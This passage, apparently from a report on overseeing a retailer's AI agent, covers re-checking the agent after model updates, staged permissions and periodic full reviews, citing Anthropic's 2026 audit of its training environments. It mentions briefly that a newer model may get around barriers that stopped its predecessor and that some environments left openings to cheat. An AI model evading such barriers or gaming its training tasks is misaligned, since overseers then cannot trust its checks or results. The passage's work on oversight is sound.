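Reusing earlier results saves the least work after a model update, the most frequent change in this example, because nearly every result about the agent's behaviour depends on the model. A more capable model may also find a way around a barrier that stopped its predecessor.

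Running the old and new models on the same tasks can reduce the review work, since staff need to read only the runs where the two differ. This comparison reveals large changes but would often miss an increase in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, because in 300 tasks the expected number of failures would rise only from 0.3 to 1.5. The retailer could then give the new model a small share of real tasks at the approved-changes stage, while the old model keeps its permissions. Each version needs its own identity so that staff can tell from the logs which one made a mistake. Running both versions depends on the provider continuing to offer the old one.

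Checking only what changed also requires someone to know what each result depends on, and small mistakes can build up between full checks. Anthropic had a comparable problem with its model-training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its reviewers could vet them, and in April it stopped all changes for about a month. In that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. It then required every repaired environment to pass a new review before another training run.

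The result supports an occasional full review, although it comes from training environments rather than agents awaiting production permissions. Anthropic also found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a review helps only if people have time to investigate its findings. A sensible compromise for the retailer would be a full review every three months and before any increase in the agent's permissions, with narrower checks after other changes. After each model update, the agent would go back to making only changes that had been approved until the behaviour trials were complete.
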